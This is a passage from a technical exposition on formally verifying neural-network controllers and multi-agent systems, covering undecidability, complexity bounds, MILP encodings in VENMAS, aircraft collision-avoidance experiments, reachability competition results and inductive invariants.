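The same applies to VCAS[2], where the pilot's local state contains only the climb rate and the last advisory. If ⟪own⟫X³ safe is true, a suitable acceleration exists in every state that can arise, but the choice may depend on an altitude that the pilot doesn't know.

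A verdict of "false" is more informative because it means that no strategy guarantees φ, including those the group could carry out. One can confirm that a particular strategy is feasible by writing it into the protocol, with one permitted action for each local state, and then proving φ on every path. The agent can follow any strategy that passes this check because protocols depend only on local states.

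### No algorithm without a horizon

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the correct answer to every instance in finite time. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops. One can prove that another problem is undecidable by showing that solving it would also solve the halting problem.

*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) does this for a loop that contains almost nothing except a ReLU network, with an environment that only copies the network's output back to its input. The programs run on a two-counter machine, which has a numbered list of instructions and two counters that hold whole numbers. An instruction can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from a counter that is not 0, jump to another line if a counter is 0, or stop. The halting problem is undecidable even for these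 machines.

The machine's state consists of three numbers, which are the current line and the values of the two counters. The network computes the next state from these numbers. For each instruction except "stop", it has a subnetwork and a few extra nodes that detect whether the current line n is the instruction's line ℓ. For example, they can compute ReLU(1 − ReLU(n − ℓ) − ReLU(ℓ − n)), which is 1 if n = ℓ and 0 for every other whole number n. If n = ℓ, the subnetwork carries out its instruction. Otherwise it returns the three numbers unchanged.

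Suppose the program has ten lines, the machine is on line 4 with its counters at 7 and 2, and line 4 adds 1 to the first counter. Eight of the nine subnetworks return (4, 7, 2) and one returns (5, 8, 2). The network adds the nine results and subtracts eight copies of its input, which leaves (5, 8, 2).

The loop reaches the line number of "stop" if and only if the program halts. An algorithm that could always decide whether such a loop reaches a given set of states would therefore solve the halting problem. The theorem holds for a single initial state and networks with whole-number weights, three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers. One hidden layer is enough if the number of inputs may grow with the program.

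*Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021) had already proved undecidability for one neural agent by encoding a Turing machine's memory as two numbers. This memory is an unlimited tape of symbols, which a head reads and writes one at a time. The symbols to the left of the head become the decimal digits of one number, and the symbols to the right become the digits of the other. If the symbols to the left are 2 and then 1, counting outwards from the head, the number is 0.21. To write a 1 and move right, the system adds 1 to this number and divides by 10, which gives 0.121.

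Either the environment or the agent's network can do this arithmetic. If the environment does it, the agent needs only one action, which it repeats forever, so limiting the agents to finitely many actions, as neural interpreted systems do, doesn't avoid the problem.

Hosseini and colleagues prove that verifying LTL formulas is undecidable for teams of agents with memory. This is unsurprising, because their model includes memoryless agents as a special case.

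### What a fixed horizon changes

If the horizon is fixed and the model is piecewise linear, the search for a violation can be written as a finite set of linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. A solver can determine whether these constraints have a solution. Hosseini and colleagues use this to prove that bounded LTL is decidable, including for agents with memory. Akintunde and colleagues prove the same for their bounded strategic logic.

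Both results depend on piecewise linearity. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, if the physical system has non-linear dynamics, safety is undecidable even over a limited time interval, whatever the controller.

Decidable problems also differ greatly in difficulty. Bounded safety with a single agent is the easiest case here. An initial state and a path of at most k steps to a bad state are enough to demonstrate a violation, and anyone can check them quickly by running the system. Problems whose "no" answers have short, quickly checkable evidence form the class coNP. Akintunde and colleagues show in the 2021 article that bounded safety with one agent is coNP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in that class. The problem is this hard even for a single step, because verifying one network is already that hard. By this measure, running the loop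 for a fixed number of steps is no harder to verify than checking the network once, although it makes individual instances larger.

Properties that mix "on every path" with "on some path" are harder, as a comparison with quantified Boolean formulas shows. An example of such a formula is

∀x ∃y ((x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y)).

It is true, because whatever value x has, y can take the opposite one. If the quantifiers change places, so that one value of y has to work for both values of x, it becomes false. Deciding formulas of this kind is among the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. ("Moderate" means that the memory grows at most like some fixed power of the size of the problem.)

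The 2021 article translates every such formula into a verification problem:

1. The state has one entry for each variable, and at the start all of them are unset.
2. At each step the agent's network points to the first unset variable, and the environment sets it to true or false non-deterministically. After m steps, the paths have branched into all 2ᵐ combinations of values.
3. The network counts how many of the bracketed conditions are true.
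4. The property has an AX for each ∀ and an EX for each ∃. For the example it starts with AX EX and requires that both conditions be true.

The system has this property if and only if the quantified formula is true. Verification against bounded CTL is therefore PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. The same is true for the bounded strategic logic, because it includes AX and EX. The construction needs only one initial state, so the difficulty comes from the alternation of choices rather than from having infinitely many initial states.

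### How agents and steps multiply

Akintunde and colleagues get an upper bound by considering how large the set of constraints can become, which in the worst case has a separate copy of the system for every branch. If each of K agents has b options at every step and the environment has one, there are bᴷ joint actions per step and bᴷᵈ sequences of joint actions over d steps. With two options per agent, the number of sequences grows as follows.

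| Agents | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1,024 | about 1 million |
| 5 | 32 | about 34 million | about 10¹⁵ |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 10¹⁵ | about 10³⁰ |

VCAS[2] with a horizon of five steps has 1,024 sequences. A third pilot with two options would multiply that number by 32, and five more steps would multiply it by 1,024.

Some properties can be checked without encoding every branch. A solver can refute "safe at step d on every path" by finding one path that is unsafe at that step, so the constraints grow in proportion to d, although in the encoding of Akintunde and colleagues they still grow exponentially with the number of agents. To refute "safe at step d on some path", the solver has to show that all the paths from some initial state are unsafe at that step, so the encoding includes all of those paths.

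A solution to these constraints is evidence of a violation, and checking it takes at most exponential time in the size of the original problem. Verification is therefore in coNEXPTIME, both for bounded CTL with one agent and for the bounded strategic logic with many agents.

The lower bound, PSPACE, lies inside the upper bound, coNEXPTIME, and complexity theorists generally expect coNEXPTIME to contain much harder problems, though nobody has proved it. In their 2020 paper, Akintunde and colleagues trace the gap between the bounds to the open question of whether, when some initial state leads to a violation, there is always one that can be written down with reasonably few digits. If there is, verification against their logic is PSPACE-complete, and bounded safety is coNP-complete for any number of agents. An algorithm could then try the short initial states one at a time and explore the tree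 of possible futures while keeping only one branch in memory.

For bounded safety, the answer is probably yes. A path of d steps has one action per agent per step, so the list of actions is short even if the number of possible joint actions is huge. Once the path is fixed, there are few constraints, and if a small set of linear constraints has a solution, it has one that is short to write down.

There is reason to expect the same for the full logic. Once all the choices and active nodes on every branch are fixed, each branch imposes linear conditions on the same initial state. There may be exponentially many conditions, but by a standard result about linear inequalities, the length of the shortest solution depends on the number of unknowns and the length of each condition, not on the number of conditions. If this argument works for every system the model allows, the PSPACE lower bound is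 exact. That would reduce the memory needed in the worst case, but the algorithm might still have to visit every branch.

### What undecidability leaves possible

The undecidability theorems rule out an algorithm that works for every system, but not a proof about a particular one. For the two cars, a short argument is enough. If the gap is between 3 and 6, the next gap is too, so a gap that starts in that range never falls below 3. Some tools can find such arguments automatically, but they must sometimes answer "unknown" or run forever.

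Undecidability also affects safe and unsafe systems differently. Schilling and Zimmermann show that, for a class of environments that includes models of adaptive cruise control, an algorithm can compute the states reachable after one step, two steps and so on. This search eventually finds a bad state if the system can reach one, but it may never end if the system is safe.

It follows that no sound method can prove the safety of every safe system in this class. If there were one, we could run it alongside the search for a bad state. One of the two would always finish, and the problem would be decidable after all.

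The undecidability proofs also rely on numbers that no real computer can store. The counters of the two-counter machine can grow without limit. The numbers that encode the Turing machine's tape stay below 0.3, but they may need unlimited digits. Restricting altitudes and speeds to fixed ranges, as VCAS[2] does, is therefore not enough to make unbounded properties decidable.

Restricting both the range and the precision of the numbers makes the problem decidable, because the system then has finitely many states and an algorithm could in principle examine them all. In practice there are far too many. Three 32-bit numbers have 2⁹⁶ possible combinations, about 8 × 10²⁸, and checking them at a billion per second would take about 2.5 trillion years.

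## Exact proofs over a fixed number of steps

The linear and whole-number constraints that make bounded properties decidable form a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) whose solutions describe paths on which the requirement fails. Any solution is therefore a counterexample. If a solver shows that there is no solution, it has proved the requirement for every initial state. *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2018) applied this method to a single agent in a deterministic environment. In 2020 Akintunde and colleagues extended it to several agents and their strategies. Their tool, VENMAS, generates the MILPs and passes them to Gurobi, a commercial solver.

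### Encoding a ReLU node

Suppose a ReLU node receives a number z between −2 and 3 and outputs x. Four constraints describe it exactly, with the help of a binary variable δ, which must be 0 or 1:

- x ≥ 0
- x ≥ z
- x ≤ 3δ
- x ≤ z + 2(1 − δ)

If δ = 1, the last constraint becomes x ≤ z, which together with x ≥ z gives x = z. Since x ≥ 0, z cannot be negative in this case. If δ = 0, the third constraint becomes x ≤ 0, so x must be 0, and x ≥ z means that z cannot be positive. A whole network needs one such group of constraints for each node and a linear equation for each weighted sum.

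The 3 and the 2 come from the bounds on z, which the tool has to calculate beforehand. If the bounds are too narrow, the constraints exclude inputs that can really occur, and the solver may miss a violation. Bounds that are too wide don't cause missed violations, but they slow the solver down. A MILP solver typically starts by letting δ take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem much easier. If this relaxed problem has no solution, the original has none either. Otherwise the solver picks a binary variable with a fractional value and tries 0 and 1 separately, a procedure called branch and bound. At z = 0 the relaxed constraints allow x to be as high as 1.2, although the true output is 0. With bounds of −20 and 30 they would allow 12, so the solver would probably have to split the problem more often.

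The version of VENMAS that Akintunde and colleagues described in 2021 calculates bounds by passing the range of initial states through the networks while tracking how each node depends on the inputs. Plain interval arithmetic doesn't track this dependence. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, it gives bounds of −1 and 1 for x − x. When the bounds show that a node is always active or always inactive, its δ is known in advance, so the solver doesn't need to split on it.

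### Two steps of the car-following example

In the car-following example, the gap d starts between 4 and 6, and the follower's percept is p = ReLU(d − 3). Each step t needs the following constraints:

- The rule. A binary variable βₜ records what the follower does. If βₜ = 1, then pₜ ≤ 2 and fₜ = 1 (brake). If βₜ = 0, then pₜ ≥ 2 and fₜ = −1 (speed up).
- The leader's choice. lₜ = −λₜ, where λₜ is binary. Nothing else restricts λₜ, because the leader may always hold its speed or slow down.
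- The environment. dₜ₊₁ = dₜ + fₜ + lₜ.
- The network. pₜ₊₁ = ReLU(dₜ₊₁ − 3), written as four constraints like those above.

Commercial solvers directly accept if-then conditions like those in the rule, as indicator constraints. The second step repeats the first with new variables and the same network weights. At the start, d − 3 is between 1 and 3, so the node is certainly active. After one step, interval arithmetic shows only that the gap is between 2 and 7, so the node needs a binary variable. The two steps together therefore involve five binary variables, with 32 combinations.

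To prove that the gap is never below 3, the solver has to show that d₁ and d₂ are both at least 3. This is easy for d₁. If the follower brakes, the gap cannot shrink, so it stays at 4 or more. If the follower speeds up, the gap was at least 5 and falls by at most 2, so d₁ is at least 3. For d₂ there are four cases.

| Follower's two actions | Condition on the gaps | Lowest possible d₂ |
|---|---|---|
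| brake, brake | d₀ ≤ 5 and d₁ ≤ 5 | 4 |
| brake, speed up | d₀ ≤ 5 and d₁ ≥ 5 | 3 |
| speed up, brake | d₀ ≥ 5 and d₁ ≤ 5 | 3 |
| speed up, speed up | d₀ ≥ 5 and d₁ ≥ 5 | 3 |

A gap below 3 is therefore infeasible, which proves the requirement over two steps for all of the infinitely many starting gaps. If the requirement were a gap of at least 4, the solver would find a counterexample such as d₀ = 5.5, in which the follower speeds up, the leader slows down and the gap shrinks to d₁ = 3.5.

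The encoding differs slightly from the original rule because MILP solvers don't accept strict inequalities. In the original rule, the follower speeds up only if p > 2, but the encoding uses p ≥ 2, so at a gap of exactly 5 the encoded follower may or may not speed up. The solver will still find any real violation, but it can also report a false one. For example, the real gap always stays above 3, but if we tried to prove that, the solver would report a path on which the follower speeds up at a gap of exactly 5 and the gap falls to 3.

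The requirement raises the same problem because its negation, d < 3, is strict. One would therefore use the solver to find the smallest possible gap and compare it with 3. In their 2021 article, Akintunde and colleagues instead allow only strict inequalities in requirements, so the negation of d > 3 is d ≤ 3, which a solver accepts.

Larger systems can be encoded in the same way. In VCAS[2], a modeller can represent the choice of the highest-scoring advisory with nine binary variables that add up to 1, and constrain the chosen advisory's score to be at least as high as the others. If the bounds show that some advisories were impossible, the 2021 version of VENMAS leaves the networks for those advisories out of the program.

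### How strategies become constraints

To check a strategic property, the solver can pick some of the choices but must cover every option for the others. The first property in the VCAS[2] experiment, ⟪own⟫Xᵏ safe, requires that the ownship can make the aircraft safe at step k. For one step, this means that at least one of the ownship's accelerations leads to a safe state whatever acceleration the intruder chooses. The solver looks for a violation, which is an initial state from which, for every ownship acceleration, some intruder acceleration leaves the aircraft within 100 feet of each other vertically.

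Akintunde and colleagues encode "all of these" by giving each acceleration of the ownship its own successor state and constraints, all of which must hold together for the same initial state. They encode "one of these" with binary variables that add up to 1, each of which switches on the constraints for one acceleration of the intruder.

The second property, ⟦int⟧Xᵏ safe, requires that the intruder cannot prevent safety. It fails over one step if the intruder has an acceleration that leads to an unsafe state whichever acceleration the ownship chooses. This property is weaker than the first, as in the example of Ann and Bob.

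Over several steps, the constraints for each step are nested inside those for the step before. With two options per pilot, each state needs two successors, so five steps need 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 successors. The 30 successors from the first four steps each require two new advisories, from networks with a combined 630 hidden nodes. A single program therefore contains at least 18,900 ReLU nodes, although the bounds may determine in advance whether some of them are active.

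### One large program or many small ones

The encoding described so far is monolithic, because it puts everything into one program and leaves every choice to the solver. Akintunde and colleagues also developed a compositional encoding, which creates a separate program for each way of making the "one of these" choices. If any of these programs has a solution, the property is false and the search can stop. If none does, the property is true. The programs are independent, so several processors can work on them at once.

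In the car example, the leader has four possible sequences of actions over two steps, so there would be four programs. Strategic properties need far more. To violate the first VCAS[2] property over one step, the intruder must choose one of two replies to each of the ownship's two accelerations, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 programs. Over two steps, each reply is followed by one of 4 one-step plans, which gives (2 × 4)² = 64. For the second property, the intruder makes one choice and then needs a plan for each of the ownship's two accelerations. The definition of the encoding gives the following totals.

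| Steps | Programs for "the ownship can ensure safety" | Programs for "the intruder cannot prevent safety" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 64 | 8 |
| 3 | 16,384 | 128 |
| 4 | about 1.1 billion | 32,768 |
| 5 | about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | about 2.1 billion |

### The 2020 experiment with two aircraft

Akintunde and colleagues tested both properties for one to five steps on a desktop computer with an Intel Core i7-7700K processor and 16 GB of memory. They used all four starting altitudes and limited each run to an hour. They compared the monolithic encoding with the compositional one, which they ran both sequentially and in parallel. The monolithic encoding took the following times, in seconds, to settle the first property. A dash means the run timed out.

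| Steps | −30 feet | 10 feet | 50 feet | 90 feet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 4.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 303 | 994 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| 4 | – | – | 3.20 | 3.40 |
| 5 | – | – | 9.63 | 9.22 |

The second property took about as long, except that three steps from −30 feet took 907 seconds instead of 303. From 50 and 90 feet, the solver settled both properties over five steps in under 10 seconds. From −30 and 10 feet, it failed at four steps. Adding the third step had multiplied the time for the first property by about 570 from −30 feet and about 240 from 10 feet. If adding the fourth did the same, the four-step check would take two to three days.

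The compositional encoding settled no case with four steps. Run in parallel, it settled three steps for the first property only from −30 feet, in 104 seconds, and for the second property from all four altitudes, in 55 to 565 seconds. This difference is unsurprising, since at three steps the first property needs 128 times as many programs as the second. For the second property over three steps, running in parallel cut the time from 1,824 to 565 seconds at 10 feet but raised it from 22 to 55 seconds at −30 feet.

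Even so, the compositional encoding was faster than the monolithic one at three steps from −30 feet. Akintunde and colleagues suggest that the compositional encoding did better from −30 and 10 feet because the search can end as soon as one program is found to have a solution. They think the monolithic encoding did better from 50 and 90 feet because a solver can show that one program with tight bounds has no solution faster than it can show the same for many programs.

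This explanation, which would make the properties false in the first group and true in the second, cannot hold for every horizon. From a start near 50 feet, the relative altitude after one second is at most 52 + 10 + 11.7 = 73.7 feet, even if both pilots accelerate apart as hard as the model allows. The aircraft are still less than 100 feet apart in altitude, so both properties fail at step one. The explanation may hold for longer horizons, where the differences in running time are largest.

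### Ten steps with one aircraft

The 2021 article reaches ten steps with a simpler system. Only the ownship has an advisory system, and the intruder flies level. Each network has 100 hidden nodes instead of 315, and the pilot chooses from up to three accelerations. The aircraft must be more than 100 feet apart vertically at step k on every path. This property is also easier to check, because one bad path is enough to refute it.

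The intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below the ownship, which is descending at one of twelve speeds between 19.5 and 43.5 feet per second. At 19.5 feet per second, the aircraft stay more than 100 feet apart for all ten steps. At higher speeds, the ownship enters the unsafe region before it recovers.

For a descent of 22.5 feet per second, VENMAS returned a counterexample that can be checked by hand. The system advises a climb at every step, and the pilot accelerates upwards at g/4, or 8.05 feet per second squared. If the intruder's relative altitude starts at −129 feet, it is −110.525 feet after one second, −100.1 after two and −97.725 after three. This path meets the requirement for step two but not for step three, because the ownship does not slow its descent quickly enough even though it follows every advisory.

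The monolithic encoding gave an answer for ten steps in under 3 seconds at every descent speed up to 37.5 feet per second. At 39 it took 68 seconds, at 39.5 about 22 minutes, and at 43.5 it timed out. Akintunde and colleagues attribute the slow cases to starting positions near the boundary between safe and unsafe. The bounds there are too loose to decide whether the system is safe, so the solver has to split the problem many more times. A designer who wants to find that boundary exactly may therefore face the longest running times.

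With three possible accelerations at each step, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of choices over ten steps. The compositional encoding took about 170 seconds even in cases that the monolithic one solved in less than a second. A shortcut saved some time by discarding programs whose bounds already ruled out a violation. For example, a value between −116 and −112 cannot satisfy a constraint that requires at least −100.

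The ranking reversed in the article's other experiment, FrozenLake, in which an agent crosses a slippery grid of nine tiles. Two tiles are holes and one is the goal. Wherever the agent tries to go, it may slip to the left or right instead. Its decisions come from a network with 64 hidden nodes, trained with rewards for reaching the goal. VENMAS proved that the agent avoids the holes for ten steps, but also that it is not guaranteed to reach the goal at any particular step up to the tenth.

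The compositional encoding proved the agent safe for eight steps in 10 seconds and for ten steps in under two minutes. The monolithic encoding took 58 minutes for eight steps and timed out at nine. The agent starts on a known tile and each compositional program fixes the direction of every slip, so the program can calculate the exact next tile. The monolithic program has to use bounds that cover all three possible tiles. The model represents a position by nine numbers, with a 1 for the occupied tile and 0 for the rest, so these bounds also include impossible positions, such as the agent being on three tiles at once. The bounds become looser at each step as they pass through the network.

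It is therefore hard to predict which encoding will be faster. Akintunde and colleagues concluded in 2020 that verifying small systems is feasible but that scaling up remains a challenge. Later work has improved the encodings. Hosseini and Lomuscio's *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* presents a more optimised MILP method for single agents with recurrent networks, which keep a memory between steps. Hosseini and colleagues treated several agents with memory in 2025.

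### Rounding errors

The theorems behind VENMAS assume exact real numbers, but Gurobi calculates with double-precision floating-point numbers, which have about 16 significant digits. By default, it also accepts a constraint as satisfied if the error is at most 10⁻⁶. An error of 10⁻⁶ would grow to 10 at the output if each of seven layers magnified it tenfold. Even an error that doesn't grow can change which action the rule selects if a percept is close enough to a threshold.

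The tolerance may lead the solver to report a false counterexample. This is easy to detect by running the system from the reported initial state, preferably with more precise arithmetic.

Rounding could also make the solver discard a real violation, which is worse because VENMAS would then report a false property as proved. The tool as a whole is therefore not strictly sound, even though the encoding is. For example, if the calculated upper bound on a node's input were slightly too low, the constraints would exclude inputs that can occur. A false proof provides no run of the system to check, so someone checking it would have to examine every branch that the solver discarded, and there may be very many.

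A partial remedy is to prove slightly more than necessary, such as a separation of 101 feet instead of 100. This protects against a small error in the final altitude, but not against one that changes an advisory several steps earlier. A stronger remedy is to calculate with exact fractions, or to have the solver record why it discarded each branch so that a separate program can check the record exactly. Both take extra time in a method that already struggles with four steps. Akintunde and colleagues did neither in these experiments and relied on Gurobi to handle any further numerical problems. Their results are exact in the sense that the encoding approximates neither the networks nor the rules, but the proofs depend on Gurobi's rounding errors being harmless.

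## Enclosing the reachable states and proving properties for all time

Exact methods soon become slow because they track precisely which states the system can reach. A verifier can often cover more steps with an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and possibly some unreachable ones. If every state in this set meets the requirement, so does the system. If some state doesn't, the result is "unknown", because the system may never reach that state.

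### Propagating bounds

The simplest over-approximation is a lower and an upper bound for each variable. A tool computes the bounds for the next step by applying interval arithmetic to every operation in the loop, which takes only a few times as long as simulating a single run.

In the car-following example, the gap starts between 4 and 6, so the follower may brake or speed up, which changes the gap by between −1 and 1. The leader changes it by between −1 and 0. Adding these ranges gives a lowest gap of 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 and a highest of 6 + 1 + 0 = 7. The property requires a gap of at least 3, so the proof fails even though the property is true.

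A gap of 2 could arise only if the follower sped up at a gap of 4, which the rule forbids. The bounds allow it because they record the possible gaps and the possible actions separately, without recording which actions go with which gaps. The bounds become looser at the next step, widening from 2 and 7 to 0 and 8.

The tool can recover the connection by splitting the starting range where the rule changes. The follower brakes at gaps from 4 to 5, which leads to gaps from 4 to 6. It speeds up at gaps above 5, which leads to gaps between 3 and 5. Together these ranges cover 3 to 6, which is enough for the proof. But splitting takes a lot of computation when there are many variables, since ten intervals for each of six variables make a million boxes.

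### Sets that keep variables linked

Reachability tools therefore use sets that preserve some of the connections between variables. Suppose we write the starting gap as 5 + a, where a is an unknown number between −1 and 1. The percept is then 2 + a, with the same a. The follower brakes exactly when a ≤ 0, and the tool can use this when it computes the next gap. A zonotope is a set in which every variable is a constant plus multiples of shared unknowns.

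A ReLU node whose input may be positive or negative doesn't fit this form, so the tool has to approximate it. If the input z is between −2 and 3, the output always lies between 0.6z and 0.6z + 1.2. The tool can write the output as 0.6z + 0.6 + 0.6e, where e is a new unknown between −1 and 1. This keeps most of the output's dependence on z but adds some error.

Other kinds of sets can have curved boundaries. CORA, one of the tools in the ARCH-COMP competition, uses polynomial zonotopes, which also allow products and powers of the unknowns. Two other competitors, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach, enclose the physical motion with Taylor models, which combine a polynomial in the initial state with an interval that covers the remaining error. They need these methods because most of the competition's benchmarks describe motion in continuous time. For example, a car's network may choose a new acceleration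 every 0.1 seconds, but the car also has to keep its distance during the time between those choices.

### The latest competition results

In the 2026 round, whose results Sasaki and colleagues published in July, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. The organisers stress that they don't aim to rank the tools. These are some results for the three that attempted the most benchmarks.

| Benchmark and time window | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
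|---|---|---|---|
| Car following, 5 s | proved in 3.2 s | proved in 2.9 s | proved in 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor, 5 s | proved in 33 s | proved in 3,466 s | unknown |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller, 1 s | unknown | proved in 67 s | proved in 825 s |
| Robot navigation, standard training, 6 s | proved in 412 s | proved in 135 s | no proof |
| Robot navigation, robust training, 6 s | proved in 2.3 s | proved in 22 s | proved in 7.6 s |
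| Spacecraft docking, 40 s | unknown | no result | unknown |

The navigation results suggest that training a network differently can make it easier to verify. Both controllers do the same job and have two hidden layers of 64 nodes, but CORA verified the one trained on whole sets of inputs, rather than single points, about 180 times faster.

Some successful verifications cover only a fraction of the original starting states. JuliaReach could verify the quadrotor only after the tool's developers shrank the starting range to a hundredth of its width in each of six variables, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume. CORA verified a pole balanced on a cart, but only for a starting range with 40 percent of the original width in each of four variables, or about 2.6 percent of the volume. The cart's controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so the tool has to pass its sets through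 the network 500 times. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that so many control steps make the enclosures too loose.

The docking benchmark has remained unsolved, even though its network is small and its physics are simple. The spacecraft must keep its speed below a limit that rises with its distance from the target. This requirement is non-linear because speed and distance are both square roots of sums of squares. Simulated runs appear stable, but CORA's enclosure grows until it is useless. JuliaReach's developers obtained a proof after halving the range of initial velocities.

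In the competition's aircraft benchmark, VerticalCAS, the pilot can often choose among three accelerations, but the tools did not cover all of these choices. In one version of the benchmark the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, and in another the pilot always picks the one that takes the aircraft closer to the intruder. For an initial descent of 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the first version safe but found a violation in the second, which verifying only the middle choice would have missed.

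Even the pessimistic version doesn't necessarily cover every pilot, because the acceleration that looks worst now may lead to a better advisory a second later. It seems to have been good enough in this case, since VENMAS, which checks every choice exactly, also found the system safe at 19.5 feet per second and unsafe at 22.5.

The timing of the network's decisions can matter as much. The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the network adjusts its output continuously instead of at fixed intervals. On the single-pendulum benchmark, immrax found a violation under this assumption, whereas the other three tools proved the pendulum safe when the controller updated at fixed intervals.

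Sasaki and colleagues report that the verified, falsified and unknown results are essentially the same as in 2025, though JuliaReach became much faster on several benchmarks. The networks are still small, with at most a thousand nodes and five hidden layers. Every time window is fixed, and no benchmark has two agents that both use neural networks.

### Working backwards from a collision

Reachability analysis can also start from unsafe states and compute which states could have led to them. *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies* does this for pairs of agents that both have learned controllers. If the backward search finds no more predecessors before it reaches a possible starting state, no collision can occur.

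Bak and Tran (2022) applied the idea to networks from the early ACAS Xu prototype, for which Katz and colleagues had proved open-loop properties five years earlier. Bak and Tran rounded the networks' inputs to a grid, which left finitely many cases. They then worked backwards from collisions, keeping only earlier states in which the networks would have issued the necessary turn command.

A path from a starting state to a collision could be an artefact of the rounding. So whenever the proof failed, Bak and Tran made the grid finer, until they found real counterexamples in the model, where the encounter also ended in a collision when the original networks received unrounded inputs.

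The model favoured the system by assuming perfect sensors, immediate compliance with each command, ideal turns and an intruder that flew straight ahead. These assumptions would weaken a proof of safety, but they strengthen the counterexample because the system failed even under good conditions. The result doesn't show how often such collisions would occur, and it applies only to a neural compression of an early prototype of ACAS Xu. It does show that the open-loop properties proved in 2017 were not enough to prevent collisions.

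### Agents with memory

Bounds are harder to control if an agent has memory, since an error can persist in the memory as well as in the environment. Hosseini and colleagues therefore define the state of the whole system as the environment's state and the hidden states of all the agents. They express requirements in linear temporal logic, where the basic statements are linear inequalities about the environment, such as "the altitude minus twice the speed is at most 100".

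Their method for computing bounds, bound propagation through time, takes bounds on both the environment and the hidden states and computes new ones for the next step. They illustrate it with a small recurrent network that receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, at every step. Both are between 0 and 1 and may change from step to step. The network computes

- y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- zₜ = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + zₜ₋₁), starting from z₀ = 0.

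Interval arithmetic gives a range of 0 to 1 for y₁ and 0 to 2 for y₂. With these ranges, z could apparently grow by 1 at each step, so its upper bound is 1 after one step, 2 after two and 3 after three. These bounds prove that z is at most 2 after two steps, but they don't prove it after three.

In fact, z is always 0. If x₂ is at least x₁, then y₁ − y₂ = −2x₁, and otherwise y₁ − y₂ = −(x₁ + x₂). Neither is positive, so z never grows. The bounds are loose because they combine y₁ = 1, which requires x₂ = 1, with y₂ = 0, which requires x₂ = 0. After 50 steps, the upper bound would be 50.

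A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) avoids the problem by keeping the exact connections. The "recursive MILP" of Hosseini and colleagues adds a copy of the system's constraints for each step and links it to the previous copy, so the number of variables grows in proportion to the horizon. Their tool runs bound propagation first and uses the MILP only if the bounds are inconclusive.

Even then the tool, like VENMAS, uses the bounds to determine in advance whether some ReLU nodes are active. Hosseini and colleagues call this adaptive splitting. In the small network, x₁ + x₂ can't be negative, so y₂ equals x₁ + x₂ and the solver makes one fewer case split at every step. The remaining constraints are enough to prove that z stays at 0.

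### Tests with a lunar lander and a team of agents

Hosseini and colleagues measured the benefit of this combination on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing with unpredictable wind. The lander's network has two recurrent layers of 32 nodes, and the lander's tilt must be below a given limit after a given number of steps. They compared three methods. The first, RNSVerify, from 2019, unrolls the recurrent network into a feed-forward network that grows with every step. The second is the recursive MILP on its own, which corresponds to the earlier method of Hosseini and Lomuscio. The third is the new method, which adds bound propagation and adaptive splitting to the recursive MILP. The table gives the range of running times, in seconds, for tilt limits of 6, 9 and 18 degrees.

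| Steps | RNSVerify | Recursive MILP alone | With bounds and adaptive splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22–25 | 6–7 | at most 0.1 |
| 3 | 414–440 | 26–29 | 0.2–15 |
| 5 | 7,972–8,649 | 78–84 | 50–56 |
| 7 | over 10,000 | 148–186 | 99–108 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 1,392–2,241 | 396–553 |

Bounds alone settled all the questions about the first two steps, each in about a tenth of a second. They settled only one of the three questions about the third step and none about later steps, so the remaining questions required the MILP.

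At five steps, the new method was about 160 times as fast as RNSVerify, mostly because of the recursive MILP. Adding bounds and adaptive splitting made the MILP about 1.5 times as fast at five steps and about 4 times as fast at ten. Hosseini and colleagues describe the gain at longer horizons as around an order of magnitude, which is more than their table supports. The gain does grow with the horizon, since going from five steps to ten multiplied the running time by 18 to 28 for the MILP alone and by 8 to 11 for the combined method.

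Their only experiment with several agents is Simple Spread, in which two or four agents have to cover a set of landmarks without colliding. Each agent observes the positions of all agents and landmarks, and its network has two recurrent layers of eight nodes. The agents can start anywhere in a 2-by-2 square. They check whether the first agent gets within 0.1 of some landmark and stays there, and whether it keeps returning to one.

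Hosseini and colleagues checked both requirements for horizon parameters of up to nine. Running time grew almost exponentially for both team sizes, even though each agent's network has only 16 recurrent nodes, compared with 64 in the lander's network. Bounds alone were not enough to decide any of the cases. Fast bound propagation therefore did not prevent the growth in running time that had limited VENMAS to three or four steps in its harder cases.

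### Invariants

An enclosure covers the reachable states only up to a given horizon, while an inductive invariant covers them for all time. An inductive invariant is a set of states that contains every initial state and that no step of the system leaves. If every state in the set is safe, the system is safe forever.

The short proof that the two cars never come closer than 3 uses such a set, the gaps from 3 to 6, which contains all the starting gaps, from 4 to 6. If the gap is between 3 and 5, the follower brakes, and the next gap is between 3 and 6. If the gap is above 5, the follower speeds up, and the next gap is between 3 and 5. Every gap in the set therefore leads to another gap in the set, so checking one step is enough to prove the property for all time. The starting range would not work as the set, because a gap of 5.5 can shrink to 3.5, which is outside that range.

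An invariant also solves the problem of the small recurrent network. If z is 0 before a step, it is 0 afterwards, so z = 0 is an invariant and the output never grows.

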